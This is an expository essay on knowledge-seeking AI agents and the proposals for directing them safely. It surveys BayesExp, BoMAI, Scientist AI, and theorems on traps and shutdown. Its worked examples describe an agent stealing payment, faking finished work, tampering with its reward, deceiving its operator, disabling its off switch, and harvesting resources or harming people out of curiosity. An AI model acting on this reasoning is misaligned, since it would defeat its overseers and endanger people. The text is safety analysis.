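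Someone who wants a problem solved could manufacture secrets to offer the agent in exchange. Nineteen random digits in a sealed envelope contain 63 bits, just enough for one task, and the supply is unlimited. Whether the agent would accept them depends on its hypotheses. If it has a single hypothesis under which the digits are random, they are worth nothing to the 2013 agent. If it has a separate hypothesis for each possible string of digits, it learns which one is true by opening the envelope, as with the sealed box. A designer might arrange the hypotheses this way so that people always have something to offer the agent. But then every other arbitrary fact in the world would also be worth learning, so the agent would require more information in exchange for its time.

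Any secret, manufactured or not, has to stay hidden until the agent has finished the work. Suppose the payment is 70 bits and it lies in a safe that the agent can open in 4 steps with probability 0.9. Over the same ten steps, its options are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{explore:}\quad & 10 \times 5 = 50 \\
\text{do the task:}\quad & 0.1 + 0.8 \times 70 = 56.1 \\
\text{open the safe, then explore:}\quad & 0.9 \times 70 + 6 \times 5 = 93
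\end{aligned}$$

Theft is by far the best plan. Honest work would be better only if the agent failed to open the safe at least 63 percent of the time. A bigger payment helps only if the agent is less likely to open the safe than to be paid for its work. If the agent has an even chance of opening the safe, work becomes the better plan when the payment reaches about 100 bits. If the chance is 0.9, no payment is large enough, because each extra bit raises the expected value of theft more than that of work. These figures leave out punishment, which would matter to the agent only if it reduced what the agent could learn afterwards.

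The agent could also fake the work. Suppose it can produce something that looks finished in 2 steps and then explore for 8, and that a deceived payer keeps the promise with the same probability of 0.8. With a payment of 70 bits, faking is the better plan unless the payer catches more than about 71 percent of the fakes. Although the agent can't fake the knowledge it receives, while it works for payment it has the same weakness as a reward-driven agent, because it does whatever makes the payer pay.

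### Understanding a problem without solving it for anyone

Even if the agent takes up a human problem out of interest, it has no reason to continue once it understands the problem. The agent that tested the compounds reaches that point at the tenth test. Manufacturing the drug, running the production line and treating patients may teach it a little more, mostly details. Telling the doctors which compound works would use up a turn and teach it only how they reacted.

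The agent may also stop investigating a question before a person would consider it closed. If one explanation has reached a probability of 99 percent and a single rival has the rest, only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain, and the agent can learn more from almost anything else. A hospital about to treat a million patients might want to be much more certain, because a 1 percent chance of being wrong matters enormously to the patients, but the agent considers only how much information is left to gain.

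In some fields, the gap between understanding a solution and delivering it is small. Nobody knows whether a new type of reactor works until somebody has run one, so the agent might build a prototype to find out, but it would have much less reason to build a second.

The simplest remedy is for people to read the agent's history themselves, which they could do even if it never reported to anyone. A chemist could identify the compound from the ten tests and their results. This method fails when the agent's reasoning matters more than its observations, because a person can't simply look up an explanation in the weights that the ideal agent assigns to an endless list of programs. The agent might also arrange its experiments so efficiently that nobody else could follow them.

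### Compared with an agent that works for reward

A reward-driven agent is far easier to set to work. The engineer rewards sorted screws, and the agent starts sorting. It is less certain to keep doing what the engineer intended, because it pursues the reward signal, which is only a stand-in for the task. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, which soon finds that driving in circles earns the most reward.

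Cederborg lists subtler tricks that could succeed against a human teacher. If the teacher praises more than they criticise and stops once the agent has learned the task, the agent can get more praise by learning slowly. If the teacher mostly criticises, the agent can avoid criticism by making the lessons so unpleasant that the teacher gives up. The agent can also hide its mistakes, or secretly make a mess and be praised for cleaning it up. Cederborg also cites experiments in which an agent moved to a bad position and then returned to its starting point. The teachers tended to give more praise than criticism over the whole cycle, so an agent that maximised praise could have repeated it indefinitely.

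A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to learn slowly, since that would deprive it of the information it values, and it learns as much from a harsh teacher as from a kind one. It might make a mess once to see how the teacher reacts, but it would have no reason to do so again once it could predict the reaction. Because it isn't working for a reward, it also gains nothing by pretending to have done a job. If it is doing something other than the given problem, such as weighing sand, an observer can usually tell.

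A knowledge-seeking agent is clearly harder to direct than a reward-driven one when the work is routine and the result is easy to measure. If an instrument that the agent can't reach counted correctly sorted screws, a reward-driven agent would sort them for as long as the reward continued. A knowledge-seeking agent would keep sorting only if its operators offered it new secrets every day.

Knowledge-seeking agents compare better with reward-driven agents when the task is to answer an open question. It is hard to write a reward for a correct explanation that nobody has yet, and an agent that maximises reviewers' approval may learn to write convincing explanations instead of correct ones. If the evidence fits in a closed dataset and people can read the agent's records, a knowledge-seeking agent needs neither a reward nor reviewers' approval, and its independence is only a mild inconvenience.

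Neither arrangement is reliable when the agent is more capable than its supervisors. The reward-driven agent may take control of its reward, and the knowledge-seeking agent may already know everything its supervisors could offer. Which failure does more harm depends on whether people would act on a false success. In drug safety testing, a convincing but false result could kill patients, while an agent that abandoned the task would only waste time. In sorting screws, an occasional badly sorted tray does little harm, so an agent that sometimes cheats is still more useful than one that never sorts any screws.

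## Changing the agent so that it serves human goals

The engineer with the trays of screws could not change the agent, but a designer can change what it values or let someone else choose its actions. These changes make the agent easier to direct, but they also take away some of its autonomy, and most of them again give it a reason to tamper with something.

### Adding a reward

The most obvious redesign gives the agent both motives at once:

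$$u(h_t) = r_t + \lambda\, u_{\text{KL}}(h_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is an outside reward and $\lambda$ is the value of one bit in units of reward. If a sorted tray earns 100 points and $\lambda$ is 10, then weighing a grain of sand, which yields 10 bits, is also worth 100 points. The agent sorts screws whenever it can finish a tray faster than it can weigh a grain. The engineer no longer needs a supply of secrets and can raise the reward instead.

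But the reward is also a number that the agent could raise by tampering. One might hope that curiosity would keep it honest, because an agent that values learning has other things to do than forge a number. An illustration with invented figures shows how little to expect from this. Suppose the agent starts with about a million equally likely hypotheses, which is 20 bits of uncertainty, and a bit is worth 10 units. It can't expect to gain more information than it lacks, so everything it could ever learn is worth at most

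$$20 \times 10 = 200 \text{ units}$$

in expectation. Now suppose that tampering adds 0.5 units of reward per step. After 400 steps it has brought in 200 units, and from then on it outweighs all the learning the agent could have done instead. Making a bit worth 100 units postpones this to step 4,000, but it also makes the agent ten times as expensive to direct in the meantime.

This calculation overstates how well curiosity deters tampering, because it assumes that the agent must choose between learning and tampering. An agent that forges only its reward can still observe the world and keep learning. Even if it can't do both at once, it can learn first and tamper later. A step of learning is worth more than a step of tampering as long as it yields more than 0.05 bits, which are worth 0.5 units. Once no step yields that much, the agent starts tampering with its reward signal.

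Rewarding the agent for surprise instead of information gain would remove the limit of 200 units, but the agent could then keep observing tosses of a fair coin forever, earning 10 units for each.

### Exploring in bursts

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) keeps the two motives apart. It is a reward-driven agent that sometimes behaves like a knowledge-seeking one for a while. As Aslanides and colleagues set it out, the agent has a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero over time, and it repeats the following steps:

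1. It works out how much information it would expect to gain from the best plan for learning.
2. If the answer exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows that plan for a whole burst and ignores reward.
3. Otherwise it takes the one action that promises the most reward, and then checks again.

A burst lasts for one effective horizon, the shortest stretch of turns after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total weight remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 230 turns at a threshold of 0.1 and 459 turns at 0.01. The bursts become longer as the threshold falls, but they can't take up all of the agent's time, because each one reduces its uncertainty. If the threshold stayed at 0.1 bits, an agent with 20 bits of uncertainty could expect at most about 200 bursts, or 46,000 turns of exploring.

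This is enough to give BayesExp a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Its average shortfall from the best possible policy disappears:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right) \to 0$$

Theorists call this weak asymptotic optimality. It is weak because the agent may still do badly on some turns forever, as long as they become rare enough. AIXI stayed at its lever because the corridor never looked worth the lost reward. BayesExp goes back to the corridor once the threshold falls below what it expects to learn from a trip.

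However, the guarantee makes the tampering problem worse. It applies to the reward the agent observes, so if tampering brings more observed reward than honest work, the best policy is to tamper. In the long run, an agent with this guarantee will do almost as well as that policy, so it has to learn how to tamper, whereas AIXI might never have tried.

A guarantee about the limit also doesn't ensure good performance before it. Thompson sampling, a rival design, is weakly asymptotically optimal too. Its agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight, acts on it for a whole horizon and then picks again. In the maze experiments of Aslanides and colleagues, this agent collected less reward than the ordinary reward-driven agent, partly because it kept walking to a tile where the dispenser might be and waiting there. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same planning time instead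 of the same number of samples.

### Letting a person do the exploring

BayesExp runs its own experiments in bursts, during which it ignores the reward it loses by running them. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) use expected information gain to decide when a human mentor should take over from the agent.

Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximize only the reward from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. The agent has therefore already received all of the episode's reward by the time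 its words can affect anything outside the room.

Before each episode, the agent estimates how much it would learn, about the world and about the mentor's way of acting, if the mentor chose every action in that episode. The mentor, who is not the operator, then takes over with probability

$$p = \min(1,\ \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain})$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.4 bits, the mentor takes over one time in five. In all other episodes, the agent picks the single most probable hypothesis about the world and maximises the episode's reward on the assumption that it is true. Curiosity therefore never leads this agent to try something for itself. It only makes a call to the mentor more likely.

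Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor has less and less to do. In any episode, the agent expects to gain at least $p$ times what it would learn from the mentor, and this is at least $p^2/\eta$. All the gains together can't exceed the uncertainty $H$ that the agent started with, so in expectation

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le \eta H$$

With 20 bits of uncertainty and $\eta = 0.5$, the sum of the squared probabilities is at most 10. This allows ten episodes in which the mentor is certain to take over, or a thousand in which the chance is 10 percent. The agent may still never stop calling the mentor. If the probability in episode $i$ were $1/i$, the squares would add up to less than 2, but the calls would continue forever, at longer and longer intervals.

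Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the agent collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. These results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true way of acting, and that its starting weights have finite entropy. They suspect the agent would do far better than any human. For example, if the operator supplied enough data about cancer, the agent might propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor was no good at the subject.

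The sealed room alone does not rule out tampering. As with Cohen's magic display, the agent can't tell from its experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number in the computer's memory. If the reward is the number in memory, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes that number.

To make the agent favour the first hypothesis, the design penalises hypotheses for the memory they need to compute what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by a number $\beta$ below 1, so with $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the reward must model the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1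 that the agent will eventually rely only on hypotheses under which it can't raise its reward by changing the outside world.

The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that the better programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This finding is much narrower than a claim about models of the whole world, and they present it only as a sign that people can test the assumption.

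The theorem also describes the agent in the limit, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about its behavior before then. They expect it to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to plan there. Inside the room, the agent still has a reason to give the operator convincing answers instead of correct ones. They suggest asking it, in the next episode, to make the best case against its own proposal, so that the operators gradually become better judges.

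Changing the agent in this way greatly limits what it can learn. It learns what the mentor's behaviour happens to reveal, so if no mentor ever walks down a particular corridor, the agent may never find out what is there. It also can't pursue a project whose benefits come only after the episode ends.

### Curiosity about what people want

A designer can instead leave the agent curious but narrow what it is curious about, for example to what people want. Suppose a household robot has to find out how much noise a resident tolerates, on a scale of 1,024 levels. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, each answer gives 1 bit of information, and ten answers identify the level. If it had to choose all its questions in advance, it might need about a thousand.

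Machine learning researchers call this active learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to goals that are hard to write down. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and several neural networks learned to predict which clip people would prefer. The system then asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. Choosing questions this way explains only part of the system's success, since it made the results worse on some tasks.

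An agent that was curious only about people's preferences would be excellent at learning them but wouldn't act on them. Once it knew how much noise the resident tolerates, for example, it would have no reason to be quiet. It would at least have no more motive to plant preferences in people than to use the delusion box.

To make the agent useful, the designer must also motivate it to satisfy the preferences it has learned. The system of Christiano and colleagues does this by maximising the reward that its networks predict. An agent with this motive benefits if people are easy to please or fool. OpenAI reported that one simulated robot, meant to learn to grasp an object, instead put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

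### Curiosity about chosen topics

The agent's interest could also cover the world in general, but with some topics counting for more than others:

$$u = \sum_k w_k \times (\text{information gained about topic } k)$$

In the earlier example of the doctor and the beach, the agent could learn 10 bits from a grain of sand and 0.47 bits from a perfect medical test. The agent will run the test first only if a bit about sand counts for less than 0.047 times as much as a bit about disease. Somebody has to set such a weight for everything that might distract the agent.

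*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to pick the tasks worth learning, because such models have learned a good deal about what people find interesting. The method starts with an agent that practises the tasks on which it is improving fastest. This rule excludes tasks that the agent has mastered and tasks that are impossible, but not endless trivial variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six, so the language model filters those out. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised tasks at random or chose them only by their own progress. In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also writes the code for new tasks and their environments.

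Later work extends this to agents that are language models. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains one to predict its own progress on goals expressed in words. The agent can generalise to similar goals, so it doesn't have to try each one many times to find out whether it is worth practising.

The AutoDiscovery ratings suggest, however, that searching for what a language model rates as interesting may not produce more useful results. A knowledge-seeking agent would also have a reason to influence the judge. If it could study only approved topics, it would gain by getting informative ones approved, for example by describing a study of the beach as a geological survey.

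A human tutor could suggest the goals instead. Sigaud and colleagues want agents that set their own goals but also adopt goals from the people around them, as children do. Ordinary users could then guide the agent without writing a reward function. Their paper offers a roadmap and a checklist of abilities that current agents lack, so it doesn't show how well this works. The approach would also need an agent that, unlike Orseau's, gives some weight to a tutor's aims.

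### Keeping the knowledge without the agent

All these designs still act on what they learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would learn about the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. The design is close to the mixture that the ideal agent uses for its predictions, but without the planner that turns predictions into actions.

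The proposal treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and limit its effect on the world to giving probabilities. Its designers also try to train it in a way that prevents goals from arising. They want to use it to speed up research, check other AI systems' actions before they take effect, and help work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence.

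Research needs experiments, and Scientist AI would rate them by expected information gain, the same quantity that the 2013 agent maximises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how. The system makes up a candidate experiment, draws a theory at random according to its probability, and draws a result that the theory predicts. It then computes

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the result under the theory}}{\text{overall probability of the result}}$$

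and the average over many such draws is the expected gain. For the agent with one button and one lamp, the possible values are 0.42, −0.58 and 1, and they average 0.31 bits, as before. A neural network learns to estimate this average quickly, and a generator proposes experiments that score well. People then carry them out, after a further check for danger.

A system that only predicts could still have a motive to interfere. If it maximised its long-run accuracy, it would gain by making the world more predictable, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box. Scientist AI would avoid this by learning from a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its answers cannot improve its training score. The proposal warns, however, that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information, which could benefit it because its measure of information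 gain is only a trained estimate.

By July 2026 the project had a formal safety argument but no finished system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts with the training data. A system that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. The proposed system would instead record a sentence from the internet as "someone wrote X" and treat the truth of X as a separate question. It would then use a threat or a boast as evidence about the writer rather than as an example to imitate.

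Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. It sorts all possible predictors into bands by how well they score in training. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

As an invented example, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that proportion by no more than a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a predictor could cause great harm only through many coordinated errors, each of which hides a danger from the safety check. They argue that $C$ is small because no part of the training rewards such errors. The inequality is simple algebra, so the case depends on these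 two arguments, and the second is harder to verify.

The theorem does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, agents built on top of one, or interactions between several predictors. The step that separates claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the 2025 proposal does not define how much of the world the model should cover, or whether that includes human society.

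### Would the agents win anyway?

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen doubts that systems without agency can compete, and gives an economic reason first. If people account for half of a trading system's decision time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the system's speed, so a firm that removes the people will beat one that keeps them. Companies seem to be moving in this direction, and Bengio and colleagues themselves note that the leading ones are concentrating on general-purpose agents.

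Branwen's second reason applies to any system whose purpose is knowledge. Choosing what to observe is an action, and a system that can't make that choice learns less from the same effort. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, where it reached positions that had never come up in human games. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should never perform worse than a tool.

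Choosing observations is valuable, but choosing them one at a time matters more in some cases than in others. The robot that asked about noise needed ten questions because each depended on the last answer. The search for one active compound among 1,024 also takes ten tests, but a chemist could plan them all at once by giving each compound a ten-digit binary number. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The results, written in order with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, give the active compound's number, and people have to approve only one batch of tests.

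Scientist AI is a partial answer to Branwen, because it chooses experiments and leaves only their execution to people. How much the resulting delay matters depends on the field. If an experiment takes three days and approving it takes an hour, the approval adds about 1.4 percent to the time, which a laboratory could easily accept but a trading firm could not. The claim that agents never perform worse is also about ability, and an agent that could limit itself to answering questions might have goals that give it reasons not to.

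The economic argument is harder to answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then carrying out the answers. Competition gives people a reason to do this, and the paper accepts that technical safeguards won't be enough without laws and treaties. Branwen also expects people who supervise a good system to lose the skill to correct it, in which case their approval wouldn't protect anyone. However, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that narrow tools will prevail economically despite the benefits of agency.

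| Design | Who picks the problem | What still motivates tampering | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward plus curiosity | Whoever defines the reward | The reward, especially once little is left to learn | Independence from a teacher |
| BayesExp | Whoever defines the reward, except during bursts | The reward, and exploring helps the agent find ways to raise it | Independence from a teacher |
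| Boxed agent with a mentor | The operator, in each episode | The operator's approval inside the room | Its own experiments and long projects |
| Curiosity about preferences | The people it asks | Their approval, if it acts on what it learns | Interest in everything else |
| Chosen topics | A language model or a tutor | Approval for more informative topics | Free choice of subject |
| Scientist AI | Whoever asks the question | None by design, but errors in its estimate of information gain could create a motive | The ability to act, and speed |

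## What an undirected agent risks, for itself and for people

All these redesigns restrict the agent's freedom to learn. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an unrestricted agent would do to itself and the people around it.

### Known and unknown traps

KL-KSA, the agent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids any trap it knows about because it could learn nothing there. It therefore needs no rule against traps and no separate goal of survival.

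But the agent can avoid a trap only if it has reason to think one is there. Suppose it comes to a dark shaft that is equally likely to lead to caves holding 1,000 bits of information or to a bare pit it could never leave. Outside the shaft, it has 400 bits left to learn. If its horizon has room for only one of the two, the expected gain from jumping straight in is

$$1 + 0.5 \times 1000 = 501 \text{ bits}$$

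where the 1 bit comes from finding out where the shaft leads. That is better than 400. If the agent can drop a stone first and tell from the echo what is down there, it does better still, because it can stay outside if the shaft ends in a pit:

$$1 + 0.5 \times 1000 + 0.5 \times 400 = 701 \text{ bits}$$

The agent is therefore careful when its horizon is short. With a longer horizon, it would first learn the 400 bits outside. It would then lose nothing by jumping into the pit and gain nothing by dropping the stone first, even though it had an even chance of staying in the pit forever. Being stuck is bad for this agent only if it could have learned more elsewhere.

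Sometimes an agent has no safe way to test an action before taking it. A LessWrong post on performance guarantees in classical learning theory describes two possible worlds. In one, a particular first move leads to the best outcome forever and any other move leads to the worst. In the other, the reverse is true. An agent has no evidence before its first move, so no policy does well in both worlds. According to the post, learning theory has no good account of how to act in a world that might contain traps.

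Another post, on the computational complexity of RL with traps, discusses a version of Thompson sampling, which picks one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. Given enough time, an agent using this version is more or less guaranteed to fall into any trap in its environment.

### Curiosity and the cat

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result about reward-driven agents. It applies to any agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning that it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. For such an agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. This means the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction.

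Cohen and his co-authors call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can play perfectly well without being able to destroy itself. It does suit an agent in the physical world, such as a car, which can't go very far if it can't reach any cliff, river or wall.

The theorem assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of the agent's position must not approach 1:

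$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_t) < 1$$

The proof takes any recipe for acting, such as driving towards a cliff for ten seconds, and any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries the recipe in that situation a hundred times and then never again. A second world could behave in exactly the same way, except that the next attempt would bring maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. But the agent never makes the attempt that would distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same in both and never gets the maximum reward available in the second, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every recipe forever. The proof has to assume that the agent's reward is not already nearly maximal, because otherwise the agent would be missing nothing.

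If the recipe has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, the agent's chance of surviving is 37 percent after 100 attempts, 0.7 percent after 500 and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000. The agent can survive only if the opportunities stop coming, and then it counts as incapacitated. The result is slightly weaker for BayesExp, whose shortfall disappears only on average, because it requires the opportunities to keep coming at a steady rate.

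The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a first action always gives half the maximum reward. A second action gives nothing now, but may give the maximum from some unknown turn onward. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at turn 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 percent sure that the action will never give any reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops. Cohen and colleagues consider this caution reasonable, although it looked like a defect when it kept AIXI at its lever. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never found out because it would have been crazy to test it.

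The theorem doesn't directly cover a pure knowledge-seeker, because it concerns rewards from the environment and its proof needs an imaginary world that gives the maximum reward forever. No world could give KL-KSA endless information, and none of the deterministic worlds that Orseau's optimality proof covers could surprise the 2011 agent endlessly.

That isn't much comfort, however. The theorem covers BayesExp and a similar agent called Inq, which both explore the way a knowledge-seeking agent does. A pure knowledge-seeker also has its own reason to approach the cliff. In the long run, no plan can keep offering it a substantial gain. So if driving over the edge would teach it something it couldn't learn any other way, it will probably do so eventually, unless it loses the opportunity first.

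A knowledge-seeking agent does have less reason to repeat a dangerous experiment. Suppose an experiment has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, and after 20 attempts the agent can predict the results well enough to lose interest. It has an 82 percent chance of surviving all 20. An agent covered by the theorem would keep repeating the experiment until it was destroyed.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

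In these examples the agent's program is safe whatever happens to its body. Ring and Orseau also considered what would happen if the program were stored in the world, where the environment could read and change it. For comparison, they introduced a fifth agent, the survival agent, which scores 1 on every turn that its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

Under certain conditions, the best reward-driven agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. In one example, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. As long as the original program is running, it can use the delusion box to give itself a reward of 1 every turn. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is the same way the survival agent is scored. An agent built to sort screws for points could end up only protecting its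 own code.

The goal-seeking agent might also look for somewhere safe to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do this by hiding, negotiating or "eliminating threats". An engineer who can edit the agent's program would be one of those threats.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact, because it can't choose informative experiments if it becomes a simpleton. But it scores nothing for staying somewhere safe and predictable. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent behaves as designed, although the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

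The more a knowledge-seeking agent has left to learn, the more cautious it is. Suppose a site offers 20 bits of information but has a 10 percent chance of corrupting the agent's program. If the agent has 300 bits to collect elsewhere, its expected loss from a visit is 30 bits, more than the 20 it would gain, so it stays away. Once it has fewer than 200 bits left elsewhere, the visit becomes worthwhile. A survival agent would go there only if the visit might make it safer later.

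This argument is less rigorous than the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. It compares agents that already know how their world works, and for the last step Ring and Orseau replace the knowledge-seeker with a simpler agent that scores 1 each time an observation differs from its prediction. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it does what its designers intended. But the designers specified only that it should learn, and nothing in that goal protects people.

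### Instruments, energy and the off switch

A knowledge-seeking agent places no value on electricity, metal or its own continued operation, but it needs all of them to learn. Suppose it learns 5 bits per turn with its existing sensors. It could instead spend 100 turns building a telescope, learning nothing in that time, and then collect 50 bits per turn. Over a horizon of $T$ turns, the telescope is worth building if

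$$50(T - 100) > 5T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T > 111$$

With a horizon of 1,000 turns, the telescope yields 45,000 bits and the existing sensors yield 5,000. A larger telescope takes longer to become worthwhile, so an agent with a longer horizon has reason to build bigger instruments, and its utility function includes no stopping point.

The writer Brian Christian considers an extreme case of this in an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021). He admires the agent's immunity to self-deception, but warns that a superintelligent version would not necessarily be safe. He imagines it deciding to find out what is in the core of the Earth, or to build "the world's largest telescope by harvesting the entire solar system". The agent could do this without hostility towards anyone, even though people live on the material it would use.

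The agent would have a similar reason to resist being switched off. Suppose its operators are about to turn it off permanently when it still has 600 bits to learn, and trying to disable the switch would take 3 turns that it could have spent learning 15 bits. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 2.5 percent. An agent with only 10 bits left to learn wouldn't try.

The agent's motive to resist shutdown also nearly disappears if the operators promise to restart it with its memory intact and it believes them. If it is 99 percent sure that they will keep the promise, and time spent switched off doesn't count towards its horizon, it expects to lose only 6 bits by allowing the shutdown.

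These figures are invented, and a real system might not plan far enough ahead or be capable enough to carry out such plans. The maze agents looked only 6 turns ahead, so they would not have built telescopes. Still, the reasoning requires only that resources help the agent learn. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024) note in *MISR*, a set of tests for language-model agents, that seeking knowledge can be part of seeking power.

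### Is curiosity itself a drive for power?

In the telescope example, power is a means to an end. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it can also result directly from an agent's curiosity. They contrast this with earlier accounts, such as Turner and colleagues', in which agents acquire resources and avoid shutdown only to secure future reward.

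Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens next. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of actions $z$ can carry about the resulting future $h$:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p} I(z; h)$$

An agent in a locked cell that looks the same whatever it does has an empowerment of 0 bits. In a hall with eight doors that reliably lead to different places, its empowerment is 3 bits. If every door led to a place chosen at random, its empowerment would be 0 again, because the agent's choice would not affect where it ended up.

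Suppose an agent can choose between a region where it has many options and one where it has few, and both bring the same short-term reward. An agent that considered only that reward would be indifferent, while one that valued empowerment would go where it had more options. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that the ideal reward-driven agent also has this tendency. They work with Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible future, and derive a relation that amounts to

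$$\text{estimated empowerment} = \text{true empowerment} - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \zeta)$$

The last term measures the gap between the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, $\zeta$, and the best policy, $\pi^*$. This gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment.

The equation alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. When the last term disappears, the estimate rises to the true empowerment of the agent's current position, but the agent doesn't necessarily move to one with more empowerment. To argue that it does, Hayashi and Takahashi rely on the plausible but informal claim that earning high reward often requires control, and they present no experiments.

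Their result also concerns agents that pursue reward, and empowerment is different from information gain. An agent that knew where each of the eight doors led would have 3 bits of empowerment in the hall but nothing to learn there, so a knowledge-seeker would leave. It would want control over its surroundings only where control helped it to learn, so the argument about telescopes and off switches is a better guide to its behaviour.

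### Would it keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer for people. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but this didn't seem realistic. He proposed instead to build a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because he thought humanity was "much more interesting than not", just as he found Earth far more interesting than Mars.

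Musk preferred this plan to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could easily become bad. He presented the plan as the best he could come up with and did not claim to have proved it safe.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares Musk's unease about giving an AI one culture's values, and calls understanding the universe an admirable goal. But he thinks it can't be the whole plan, because being interested in something isn't the same as caring about its welfare. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but studying them usually harms the flies.

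A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer to compare the two groups. It might decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest was more efficient than leaving society intact. Even if it helped people flourish for a while, it would eventually know what flourishing looked like. Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, then gone back to experiments that were much worse for the rats once they had seen what happened.

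The AI might also prefer to study other subjects. Alexander imagines it replacing people with intelligent lizards after a thousand years, or finding that the least predictable thing about people is their fingerprints and growing a trillion fingers in vats. The mathematics supports this worry, because a knowledge-seeking agent values a bit of information about a fingerprint as much as a bit about a civilisation.

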